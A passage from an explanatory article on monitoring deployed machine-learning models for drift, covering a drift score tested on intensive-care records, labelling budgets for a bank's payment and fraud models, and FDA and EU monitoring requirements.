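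Afdideh and colleagues tested the score on the records of intensive-care patients at two hospitals. They compared batches from hospital B with a reference sample from hospital A, using 34 features and 100 random batches of each size. The difference between the hospitals was the same for every batch size.

| Patients in each batch | Average drift score | Batches scoring at least 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
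| 25 | 0.039 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.083 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.538 | 100% |

The same shift appears in about one of 34 features or in about 18, depending on how many patients are in the batch. The score therefore has the same fault as the p-values used to compute it. Afdideh and colleagues observe that the score for the difference between the hospitals never reached 0.90 and conclude that the rule reserves alarms for extreme changes. But the score was still rising at 1,000 patients, and if most features differ even slightly, it will pass 0.90 in a large enough batch.

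The thresholds have little support. Afdideh and colleagues attribute them to the variation in the first six rounds of the experiment, but the score was 0.000 in all six. Batches from hospital A averaged no more than 0.002, so a much lower threshold would have detected the difference with 100 patients. The rule also has a gap between 0.70 and 0.90, meant to stop the system from switching back and forth between responses. As applied in the experiment, the rule gives conditional approval at a score of 0.50 but would give full approval, with no drift alarm, at 0.80.

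One round shows why the performance checks are necessary. The drift score was zero, but the retrained model's sensitivity was 0.702, down from the original's 0.723, because the researchers had added data from the other hospital to its training set. The system sent the model for clinical review. No test on the incoming patients could have found this problem, because the patients had not changed. The drop was small enough that the system reached the same decision in only 59% of resampled datasets.

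AEGIS would be more consistent if it used a fixed batch size or counted only features whose KS distance exceeds a set margin. Even then, a model that depends heavily on one feature can fail when that feature shifts and the other 33 are stable. The hospital comparison also measured only whether the score detected a difference, so it cannot show that a model becomes unreliable at a score of 0.30.

### A label budget

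For the bank's spending categories, a member of staff can look at a payment and decide which category is right. Suppose the bank knows from long experience that the model was 92% accurate, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 89% with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The number of random labels it needs is

n = [(1.645 · √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.842 · √(0.89 × 0.11)) / 0.03]² ≈ 560.

That is about 0.6% of one day's payments. If each takes half a minute to check, the work takes less than five hours.

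A significant result here means that accuracy has fallen, but the bank may want to establish that it has fallen by more than an acceptable amount. If the bank tolerates a loss of two points, it needs evidence that accuracy is below 90%, and a model at 89% is only one point below that limit.

| True accuracy | Labels needed to show it is below 92% | Labels needed to show it is below 90% |
|---|---|---|
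| 91% | 4,700 | Within the tolerance |
| 89% | 560 | 5,700 |
| 86% | 150 | 390 |

Detecting a small drop in accuracy takes many more labels than detecting a large one. The number also depends on whether the baseline is an estimate. If the 92% accuracy comes from a labelled sample the same size as the new one, detecting a fall to 89% takes about 1,180 labels in each sample.

Eighty labels a day would give the bank 560 a week, but a weekly test at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms a year. Limiting the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5% would require about 1,360 labels a week. Alternatively, the bank could use Podkopaev and Ramdas's bounds, which allow for continuous checking.

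Labeling payments at random is less efficient for fraud. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, 560 random payments include only about six frauds, far too few to measure what share the model catches. The bank can label a larger share of the payments that its model finds suspicious and give each of those labels proportionally less weight. It still needs to label some payments that seem safe, because they include the frauds the model misses.

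### Why label when nothing seems wrong

The bank should label a random sample of each day's payments, even when there is no alarm. Otherwise, like Solozobov's label-free indicators, it will miss concept shifts that leave the inputs unchanged.

The bank also needs labels from days without alarms as a baseline for judging labels from days with alarms. If it labels payments only after alarms, it can't learn how often the model fails without one, so it can't tell whether the alarms are useful. After an alarm, extra labels from the most unusual payments can help explain it, but the bank should exclude them from its estimate of overall accuracy or reweight them.

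The people who label the data should not see the model's answer first. In the FAMOS study, radiology staff reviewed X-rays alongside AI systems' findings and accepted or rejected those findings. At one of the two sites, staff agreed with the systems more often as the sessions went on, which the researchers interpret as growing over-reliance on AI. With labels made this way, a model can seem to improve just because reviewers agree with it more often.

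Some labels can't be obtained any sooner. Solozobov reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. A daily sample then shows how the model performed four months ago, and the bank has to rely on input tests and investigators' phone calls for anything more recent.

### Whether input changes matter in themselves

Shankar and Parameswaran propose a system that estimates accuracy in real time and looks for the cause in changes to the data only after accuracy has dropped. When labels are missing, they would estimate accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy in training by its share of the new inputs. Their example is a model that predicts taxi tips in New York. If it was 80% accurate in training for rides in one district and 50% for rides in another, and 100 new rides come from the first and 500 from the second, the estimate is (0.8 × 100 + 0.5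 × 500)/600 = 55%. The method assumes covariate shift, so it is least reliable when tipping habits have changed.

Others, including Kore and colleagues in their study of chest X-rays, think a change in the inputs is worth knowing about even if accuracy holds. It may mean that a data pipeline has broken, that a hospital is receiving new kinds of patients, or that the sample used to check the model no longer resembles the people it serves, which would make a stable accuracy figure misleading.

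The FAMOS results give this view some support. The input monitor flagged X-rays that looked unusual, and most of them had quality faults that staff could correct. The number flagged means little, because the researchers set the limit so that up to about a tenth of ordinary images would exceed it. But a hospital can fix a badly taken X-ray the same day, without waiting to learn whether it led to a wrong diagnosis.

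Shankar and Parameswaran also accept that a shift can point to an engineering fault, but they object to how many alerts turn out to mean nothing. The bank can address both concerns by treating input alarms as reports about data and reserving the word "failure" for evidence about prediction errors. Pipeline faults often cause large shifts. If a software update records amounts in cents instead of euros, the KS distance may be close to 1, so a high threshold will detect the fault on the first day, weeks before the accuracy labels arrive.

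A KS test can miss data problems that simpler checks catch. Evidently AI removes empty values before it tests for drift, so if an update deletes half the entries in a column at random, the remaining values have the same distribution and the test finds no drift. Evidently AI recommends checking the share of missing values separately. Simple rules, such as one that no age may be negative, are also easier to interpret than a p-value.

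### What regulators expect

Regulation affects these choices most in medicine. Dolin and colleagues report that guidelines from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, emphasise statistically valid monitoring of a device's performance in real use. A monitor that tests only inputs would not provide that. Dolin and colleagues also cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

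Final FDA guidance from August 2025 describes how a manufacturer can get advance approval for changes to a model if it specifies what may change and which criteria each update must meet. Afdideh and colleagues point out that this guidance is not binding, unlike the European Union's Medical Devices Regulation and AI Act. European manufacturers of high-risk medical AI must satisfy both laws, which require monitoring after a product is on the market. Afdideh and colleagues find that neither the American nor the European framework specifies which measures should trigger an update, what thresholds to use or how to test for drift. A manufacturer must therefore choose its own measures, thresholds and tests and be able to justify them. Reducing the sample size until the alarms stop would be difficult to justify.

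Adverse event reports may never reveal a gradual fall in accuracy, even one that affects thousands of patients. Afdideh and colleagues cite a study of 943 adverse events involving AI devices in the FDA's database, which found that neither covariate shift nor concept shift can be reported there because neither counts as an adverse event.

Solozobov notes that rules calling for continuous monitoring or ongoing validation, including the AI Act and the US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk (SR 11-7), assume access to outcomes that a lender or card company may not have for months. Until those outcomes arrive, a bank can document which shifts its input tests would detect, which they would miss, and when it expects to have enough labels to check accuracy.
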